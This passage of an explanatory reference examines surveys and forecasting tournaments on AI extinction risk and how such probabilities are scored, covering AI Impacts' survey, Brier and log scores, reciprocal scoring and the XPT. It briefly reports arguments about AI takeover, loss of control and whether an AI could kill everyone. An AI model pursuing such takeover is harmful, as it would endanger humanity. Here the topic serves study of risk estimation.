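The true share would be 31%, not 47%. Recruiting people by topic can have a much larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event. Some of the difference from 16.2% must have other causes, because the organizers added the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of an empty box, and asked more than two years later.

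AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of AI, and their median was also 5%. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. (An appendix to the paper contains a far more dramatic figure, that 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. This is probably a mistake, because the next table in the appendix gives people who had thought more a median of 5% for the same outcome.)

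The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Neither difference should affect the median much, because it was 5% in both industry and academia and seniority had little effect on the answers. But this comparison can't show whether some people didn't respond because of their opinions.

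In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the survey and declined to take it because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024 Grace invited people who were skipping the survey to say why, and two of the twelve who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. She thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents feel this way. Even if 10% did, and all of them would have answered 0%, the median would fall only to about the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

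Critics also question the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on existential risk. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. The team also registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and the anonymized data. This is a good answer to the charge of rigging but a weaker one to Dietterich, who objected to the perspective behind the questions, since honest researchers who care about extinction will naturally ask more about it. Grace replies that half of the respondents rated everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

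Grace largely agrees with critics of the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". She combined the two outcomes to cover anything that would effectively end humanity, and she accepts that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the extinction part is small, because several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. Christiano's 2023 estimates implied a 50% chance that most people would survive an AI takeover. If the survey's respondents divided their answers similarly, their median for AI extinction would be 2.5% or lower. Headlines that report the survey as "a 5% chance of extinction" are therefore wrong.

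A different worry is that people write 5% when they mean something much smaller. Grace answers that someone who believes in 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that the many answers of 10% and 50% can't all be failed attempts to express tiny numbers. This addresses literal rounding, but it doesn't rule out that people say "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it". *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, an academic study of how people think about extinction, also found a median of 5% when Americans estimated the chance of human extinction this century from any cause. The AI researchers gave the same median for a question with a narrower cause, a broader outcome and no deadline.

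Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note that the probabilities people give in surveys, such as a long-running American study of health and retirement, have some power to predict what happens. But people know far more about their own health and finances than anyone knows about superintelligence.

The respondents also spent a median of only 16 minutes on the survey. In that time they answered six or seven questions about when AI would reach various milestones, each requiring three numbers, as well as the rest of the survey, so they can hardly have spent more than a minute or two on extinction. About 7% of them gave at least one milestone forecast in which the probability fell as the date got later, which is impossible. Grace calls the answers rough estimates and thinks they are a better reason to study the problem carefully than to act on the exact numbers.

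### The same event, different answers

Grace and colleagues found that the wording of a question greatly affects AI researchers' forecasts, which suggests that researchers don't have firm beliefs about the future of AI. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and when they would be able to do every occupation. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The gap was also over 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

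Wording may not explain the whole 69-year gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to predict when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

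Another experiment in the same survey isolates the effect of wording better. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, were given fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated the probability for each. On the question about tasks, the first group's answers put a 50% chance at 17 years, and the second group's put it at 34. Because the groups were random, the difference in format explains the doubling.

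Answers to the extinction questions were also inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. But the mean estimate was 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI in general. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 surveys, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. This is probably because a specific story is easier to imagine than a general possibility.

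The question with five outcomes produced the opposite error. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the mean for that outcome should probably have been the highest of the four, but it was the lowest, at 9%. People seem to give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five possibilities than when they are asked about it alone.

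The most extreme framing effect comes from a survey of the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute showed people ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

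The first of these is a drop by a factor of 750,000, and both answers are hard to believe. The estimate of 1 in 15 million is meant to include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and everything else, yet it is lower than the newborn's chance of becoming president. People seem to have used the examples as a scale and put extinction near the bottom. People who answer in percentages may do much the same with a scale that seems to run from 1 to 99. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. To find out, researchers could show one group the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group some common events as odds (1 in 6 for a roll of a die).

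It is unclear whether AI researchers would react in the same way. In October 2025 Grace knew of no other study that had found such an effect. She expects people with quantitative training to be less susceptible, which is reasonable. She also points out that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave slightly higher estimates, but this point is weaker, because people who expect a disaster are likely to spend more time thinking about it.

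Even if changing the format shifted AI researchers' answers by only a third as many orders of magnitude as it shifted the public's, a median of 5% would fall by a factor of about 90, to roughly 1 in 1,800. The survey doesn't show whether that would be a better estimate. But this possible dependence on format means that the median is not a measurement of the risk, and that the agreement among the four questions is less reassuring than it seems, since all of them asked for percentages.

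Question wording can mislead both respondents and the people who report their answers. One commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, argued that the summary had misreported the answers to a question about the speed of AI progress.

### What the surveys can still establish

Some conclusions hold despite these problems, even under the worst assumptions about non-response. If every researcher who ignored the invitation would have put the chance of extinction or something comparable below 10%, about 7% of those invited, or some 1,300 published AI researchers, would still have put it at 10% or more. Grace says people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and the survey refutes that. It also refutes the claim that researchers agree disaster is likely.

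Repeating a question in the same words is another way to reduce the effect of framing, because any distortion should be about equal each time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, which is good evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress. The trend in risk estimates is less clear. The mean estimate for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%, while the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. These answers don't suggest that researchers became more worried about extinction as they came to expect powerful AI sooner.

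Surveys can also ask questions that don't require respondents to choose between small probabilities such as 5% and 0.05%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, 36% of whom agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such answers still depend on wording and, like Field's agreement ratings, don't show how large respondents think the risk is. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. They were much more divided over the speed of AI development, with 35% saying that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% saying the same of faster progress.

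## Scoring forecasts, and why rare events are hard to score

Goldman thought that a track record might be the best evidence for choosing between experts. A survey about extinction can't provide one, since nobody will ever grade the answers. People who forecast elections, wars and prices build up a record over time. A scoring rule measures their skill by comparing each probability they gave with what happened.

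A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal election among 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one of the hundred becomes pope, but her forecasts don't show which cardinals are more likely to win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true instead of one in ten. But her forecasts are more useful, and both of the usual scoring rules rank her first.

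### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Scoring rules began with the weather. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, traces them to a 1950 paper by Brier on weather forecasts. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is:

(*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

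The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. A perfect forecast again scores 0, but all other scores are negative, so higher is better.

Metaculus's 70% forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine has a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a log score of ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36. Its 34% forecast from December scores 0.44 and −1.08, which is worse on both. Had Russia not invaded, the 70% forecast would have scored 0.49 and −1.20, and the December forecast would have scored better.

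Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report their true credence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The proofs are short. Suppose a forecaster's true credence is *q* and she reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

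Her report affects only (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Her expected log score is:

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression as *p* changes is (*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). It is positive when she reports less than *q* and negative when she reports more, so the score peaks at *p* = *q*.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test, such as the plain distance between *p* and *y*, which *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) gives as an example of an improper rule. Someone who believes the risk is 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% and only 0.10 for reporting 0%. Under this rule, forecasters would do best to report every risk below 50% as zero.

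Earthquake researchers have ranked forecasts with a score modeled on a betting pool. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved that this score is generally improper. In one of their examples, the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1% in each of 10,000 areas. One forecaster correctly says 0.1%, and another says a third of that. When the researchers scored each against a forecast of 0.5%, the betting score almost never favored the correct forecaster, but a third of the time it favored the one whose forecast was too low.

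Two proper rules can still treat small probabilities very differently. The Brier score depends on the absolute distance from the truth, so if the true risk is 0.1%, a forecast of 0% scores better on average than any forecast above 0.2%. The log score depends more on ratios, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. If the true chance of the world ending in 2030 were 0.1%, Huang's 0% would be an excellent forecast by the Brier score and the worst possible one by the log score. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% are fairly common. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) found enough of them in data from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open that the log score would have been unusable without adjusting them.

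### Narayanan and Kapoor's two forecasters

Suppose forecaster A puts existential risk from AI at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better track record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that A's record is no reason to prefer A's estimate. A may be slightly better on everyday questions and still overestimate rare events by orders of magnitude, and they believe no scoring rule adequately penalizes such overestimates.

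An overall Brier score mostly measures skill on uncertain everyday questions, as an example from Paleka and colleagues illustrates. It has 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips, and averages 0.125 on the Brier score, where lower is better. Another gives all the rare events 5% but has some skill on the coin flips, which lowers the score on those from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster does better overall, with an average of about 0.10.

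Narayanan and Kapoor describe a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score, each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

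They give the derivation in a footnote, writing ε for G's minimum of 1%:

1. F and G behave differently only when the true probability is below ε, which is a fraction ε of all questions.
2. On those questions, F's expected advantage is of order ε with the log score and ε² with the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it is of order ε² and ε³.
3. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so the difference between two averages over *N* questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*).
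4. F's advantage stands out only if that standard deviation is much smaller than the advantage. This requires *N* to be of order 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε = 0.01, these come to 10⁸ and 10¹². The footnote leaves out constant factors, which would raise the numbers to about 2 billion and 2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could tell from a track record that a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks.

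### Giving both forecasters the same questions

The calculation is correct, but nearly all of the difficulty comes from letting F and G answer different questions. F's advantage is small compared with the luck of who got the easier set. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by asking everyone the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to 99% of the questions and get identical scores on them, so the luck on those questions cancels out.

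Let *D* be F's lead over G on a single question. With the log score, *D* averages about ε²/4 and its variance is also about ε²/4. With the Brier score, the average is about ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average lead is 1.645 times its standard error, which means that:

*N* ≈ 2.7 × variance / average²

This gives 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000 questions for the log score and 2.7 × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000 for the Brier score. Most of those questions don't help distinguish F from G, since the two agree on them. If the organizers ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, both numbers fall by another factor of 100.

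The first row of this table gives Narayanan and Kapoor's figures. The others are this reference's own arithmetic.

| Set-up | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, constants left out | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Different questions, all with true probability under 1% | 100,000 | 23 million |
| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
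| Same questions, all with true probability under 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

These figures assume that the average lead follows a bell curve, an approximation that Serafini and colleagues warn is unreliable for probabilities near zero. The approximation is rough in the last row, where only about five of the 1,080 events would happen. A more exact calculation gives F a 93% chance of winning on the log score after 1,080 questions and a 95% chance after about 1,400, which is still a feasible number.

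The thought experiment also hardly tests the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about. When the true probabilities are spread evenly, half of those under 1% are above 0.5%, so G is usually wrong by less than a factor of two. Their complaint was about someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Mistakes that large are much easier to catch. If that person gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the chance of such a quiet record, if the forecasts were right, is:

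0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

By the same reasoning, dividing 3 by any other small forecast gives roughly the number of questions in a row that must resolve without the event to discredit the forecaster at this level. That is about 30 questions for someone who keeps saying 10%, and about 3,000 for someone who keeps saying 0.1%.

Smaller errors are much harder to detect. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often 10,000 observations would distinguish a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.033%, if researchers declare a winner only when a confidence interval rules out a tie. When 0.1% was correct, researchers would identify it 21% of the time using the Brier score and 30% of the time using the log score. In nearly all the other cases, they could not declare a winner. A tournament could therefore detect that someone exaggerates rare risks ten-thousandfold, but it would need an enormous number of questions to detect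 that someone triples them.

Mistakes in recording the outcomes make this worse. Paleka and colleagues mention error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI system looks up the answers. If 1% of the answers are wrong, about three events will be wrongly recorded across 300 questions on which nothing happened, which matches the number expected by the forecaster who said 1%. Paleka and colleagues also prove that, with such errors, a forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities can get a better log score than one who reports the true probabilities. Their formula implies that never forecasting below 1% starts to improve the expected score once about one answer in 400 is wrong. G would then beat F on average, and adding questions would make this wrong result more certain. Tournament organizers can check answers more carefully than that, but they would need a very low error rate for rare events.

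### There is no set of extinction-like questions

So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that overestimates of rare risks are undetectable in general. Their case is much stronger for extinction, because the test needs hundreds of rare events that resemble extinction, and nobody has such a set. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record is no reason to expect aliens, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious connection to them. Skill at predicting earthquakes or coups might be just as unrelated to predicting extinction from AI.

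The smaller AI disasters that Harford suggests watching are probably the closest substitute. Forecasters could give probabilities for many kinds of AI accident in many places and years, and somebody could score them a few years later. The scores would show whether forecasters exaggerate the dangers of current AI systems. They would be less informative about superintelligence, which might cause harm in ways unlike any earlier accident.

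The questions would also have to be independent, and questions about AI mostly aren't. If 300 questions fall into ten groups of 30, and all the events in a group happen together or not at all, the record contains only ten independent results. Suppose a forecaster gave every event a 1% chance. Even if 1% was right, there would be a 90% chance that none of the events happened, so their absence would be almost no evidence that the forecaster had exaggerated.

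Correlated questions can also put the wrong person at the top of the rankings. Paleka and colleagues describe a series of flips of a coin that is biased two to one, with an even chance that the bias is toward heads or tails. Before any results are seen, the honest forecast for each flip is 50%, and its log score averages −0.69. Someone who bets on a bias toward heads and always says 67% will average −0.64 if that guess is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. The average over both possibilities is about −0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's score. But in any one long series, someone who bet on heads or someone who bet on tails will probably beat the honest forecaster. The speed of AI progress could act like the hidden bias, since it affects many questions about AI. After a few years of rapid progress, the leading forecaster may just be the one who was most confident that it would come.

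Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill on other subjects doesn't fully carry over to AI. Alexander writes that techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI, and that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. That forecast has a terrible log score of −3.0 and Brier score of 0.90, although good forecasters should expect about one in 20 of their 5% events to happen. The error was also in the opposite direction from the one Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize. But like Pinker's failed predictions, the forecast concerned only what AI can do.

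### Does the log score reward high guesses?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the log score encourages people to exaggerate risks. A forecaster's score can never recover from giving 0% to an event that happens, but giving 1% to an event that doesn't happen barely lowers it. They conclude that it is rational for forecasters who are unsure of a risk to report the higher end of their range.

Comparing penalties fairly requires accounting for how often each one applies. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%. Under the log score, a forecaster who says 1%, ten times too high, loses an average of 0.0067 per question compared with one who says 0.1%. A forecaster who says 0.01%, ten times too low, loses 0.0014. For small risks, the log score penalizes overestimating by a given factor more than underestimating by the same factor. The exception is a forecast of exactly zero, for which the expected penalty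 is infinite if there is any risk at all.

The best report for an unsure forecaster is the mean of the range, weighted by how likely she thinks each value is. To see why, suppose she gives weight *w*₁ to the possibility that the risk is *p*₁ and weight *w*₂ to the possibility that it is *p*₂. The event then has an overall probability of:

*m* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂

If she reports *r*, her expected score is *m* times the score for *r* if the event happens, plus (1 − *m*) times the score for *r* if it doesn't. Someone certain that the risk is *m* would have the same expected score for reporting *r*, so under any proper rule she should report *m*. The same argument works for any number of possibilities.

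Take an even split between 0.001% and 10%. The mean is 5.0005%, or about 5%.

| She reports | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | −0.576 | 0.0500 |
| 0.1% | −0.346 | 0.0499 |
| 5% | −0.199 | 0.0475 |
| 10% | −0.215 | 0.0500 |

She does best at 5% under both the log score and the Brier score, and worse at 10%. It is fair to call her answer "the higher end", because the mean of a range that covers several orders of magnitude is usually close to the top. The log score isn't the cause, since her best answer is the same under the Brier score.

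Whether her 5% is inflated depends on how it is used, and as a probability to act on, it is not. Suppose she had to assess 1,000 unrelated technologies and was split in the same way about each. If her beliefs are right, about 500 of them carry a 10% risk and the rest almost none, so about 50 will end in disaster. With an estimate of 5% for each, she would expect 50 disasters. With 0.1%, which is halfway between 0.001% and 10% in orders of magnitude, she would expect only one.

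In another footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that proper scoring rules elicit the mean, but they suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a "true belief". If a forecaster is evenly split between 0.001% and 10%, any number in that range is a median. Her median becomes 0.001% if she moves to 51% confidence in the low value, and 10% if she moves to 51% confidence in the high one, while her mean stays between 4.9% and 5.1%. A median that can change ten-thousandfold after such a small shift in confidence is a poor guide to action. Unlike the mean, though, it does convey that she thinks the risk is about as likely as not to be negligible.

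The mean is also reliable only if the weights are. Her 5% comes almost entirely from giving a 50% chance to the 10% scenario, and it would hardly change if the low value were one in a trillion. If she chose 50% only because she had no idea, she has made the same mistake as the man in titotal's example who gave the Yellowstone supereruption 5% to avoid sounding overconfident. This mistake can inflate an estimate, but its cause is a poorly supported belief, which no scoring rule can correct before the outcome is known. She could help her readers by reporting the two scenarios and their weights along with the mean. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise advises policymakers that they can ask experts for more than a probability.

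For extinction itself, however, scoring gives forecasters an incentive to report too low a probability. Like bets on extinction, these forecasts can be settled only if humanity survives, and the log score for survival is ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = 0. A forecaster who cared only about her score would say 0% whatever she believed, so the rule is no longer proper. This is a reason for tournaments to reward something they can observe in time, such as how well each forecaster predicts the others' answers.

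## Rewarding forecasts that cannot be checked

Organizers cannot wait until 2100 to award a prize, but they can compare forecasters with one another within weeks. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reward forecasters based on that comparison. The economist Ezra Karger and his coauthor Philip Tetlock then used the method in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022.

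### How reciprocal scoring works

The organizer recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two teams that have no contact, and asks both teams the same questions. Each forecaster's prize shrinks with the squared distance between her answer and the other team's median. If that median is 2%, an answer of 3% is off by one percentage point and an answer of 10% is off by eight, so the penalty for the second is 64 times as large. The calculation doesn't use the true answer, so the organizer can pay the winners as soon as the forecasts are in.

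Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another team's answer looks like a reward for conformity. Karger and colleagues themselves mention John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest of 1936, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. They respond that it matters whom you have to predict, because the best way to guess the answer of careful people you can't talk to is usually to do the work they would do. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

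Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win only if all three agree. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because anyone who departs from it loses the prize. To get rid of the lazy outcomes, the paper makes four assumptions:

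- Anna always does the work.
- Bob and Charlie know that somebody does.
- The prize is large enough to be worth the effort.
- Everyone expects that people who do the work will reach the same answer.

The paper concludes that 500 million is then the only stable outcome, but this isn't quite right even for three people. If Bob and Charlie both say 0, neither can win by switching alone, because the other's 0 would still prevent a match. The rule that the paper recommends for real tournaments makes the problem worse, since one diligent person can't move a team's median. In two teams of eleven where everyone except Anna says 0, both medians are 0 and everyone except Anna gets the full prize. The method needs most forecasters to be diligent and to expect the same of each other. That is plausible for hand-picked superforecasters, but the rule itself doesn't ensure it.

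Diligence isn't enough either. The paper also models a forecaster who cares both about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. If her own best estimate is *t* and she expects the others to say *g* on average, her best report is:

(α*t* + π*g*) / (α + π)

When a forecaster has no reason to think the others see things differently, her guess of their forecast, *g*, equals her own belief, *t*, and she reports what she believes. But suppose the prize for matching the others matters to her four times as much as being right, and she believes 1% while expecting them to say 5%. She should then report (1% + 4 × 5%) / 5 = 4.2%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are well calibrated, so she rarely gains by expecting bias from them. That reply is good for oil prices but poor for AI extinction, where capable people are known to disagree by large factors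 and many of them think the other side is biased.

The rule also gives a forecaster a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks, such as an article in a language few people read. The paper proposes large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that somebody might discover, but not with an argument that most people have heard and find unconvincing. The paper also suggests requiring visible contributions to the discussion to discourage laziness, and keeping team membership anonymous to discourage collusion.

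The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, is more favorable to minority views. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. She earns points for accurate predictions, and also if her own answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose all the researchers predict that 20% of them will say the risk is above 5%, and 30% do. The minority who said so then score ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41 for their answer, while the majority score ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so that each expects her true answer to be more common than the group predicts. The proof that the method rewards honesty requires many respondents with shared background assumptions. Like reciprocal scoring, it can at best reveal people's honest beliefs, which may all be wrong.

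### The two tests

For the first test, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100. In another, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the winners would be drawn at random.

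On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. Rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters' estimates worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, and both worked better than offering no incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61), a difference that chance would not easily explain. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the loss of accuracy insignificant, which is true only of the main measure.

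That work also notes that the reciprocal group had to predict a separate panel's forecasts, whereas in the original design two teams predict each other's. This matters because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so the truth still indirectly influenced the reciprocal group's rewards. Neither group will get that feedback on a forecast of extinction by 2100.

The second test was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, 22 experienced forecasters in two teams predicted American deaths from Covid-19. They first gave a baseline and then estimated deaths under each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies, assuming that the government introduced the measure immediately. (Without that assumption, a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mask mandate simply because governments impose mandates when deaths are high.)

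The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize. Some later studies supported their view that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings had relatively little effect. But several found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, which the forecasters had ranked first among the single policies. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their study was stricter than most real ones in the United States.

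The baselines can be checked, and they were too low. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. A forecaster who had correctly expected 379,000 deaths would probably have earned less by reporting that number than by reporting 280,000. The close agreement between the teams shows that the method gives stable answers, but it is little evidence that those answers are right.

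In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. The average difference was only about 15%, but it might be larger on a subject where forecasters expect others to disagree with them.

### The 2022 tournament

In March 2022, Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, and that organizers should also measure how well people predict each other's judgments. The XPT put this into practice from June to October. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk. (A summary that the Forecasting Research Institute wrote with Rose Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but its tables contain answers from 88 superforecasters, so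 there can't have been only 80.)

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams. In the last stage they saw another team's conclusions and could revise their forecasts again. They could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, for accuracy on short-term questions and for predicting what others would say.

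For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. This improves on the Covid-19 design because someone who disagrees with the others can say so and still win the prize for predicting their forecasts. But that prize gives people no direct reason to work hard on their own forecasts.

These are the median answers on AI, using the tournament's definitions of catastrophe and extinction from the first section.

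| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe by 2100 and eight times theirs for extinction by then. The gap is much wider for earlier dates, and for extinction by 2030 the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters place more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk after 2050, while the experts place less than two-thirds of theirs after that date. The two groups therefore disagree partly about when AI might become dangerous.

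Forecasters who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Those who gave high estimates argued that an AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once. Even the superforecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100 (0.38% against 0.074%), but thought nuclear weapons more likely to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%). When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

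The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. People sometimes confuse these totals with the figures for AI. Karger himself makes this mistake in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). In the same interview, he warns that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities. Most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the true probability lies between 20% and 80%, while the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2030 is one in a million. It is hard to believe that they could distinguish this from one in 100,000.

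The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They remain a useful benchmark but are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that two groups of forecasters shared their evidence for four months, with money on offer for persuading each other, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The institute contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4 had appeared, and most of them still hadn't changed their minds, according to Astral Codex Ten.

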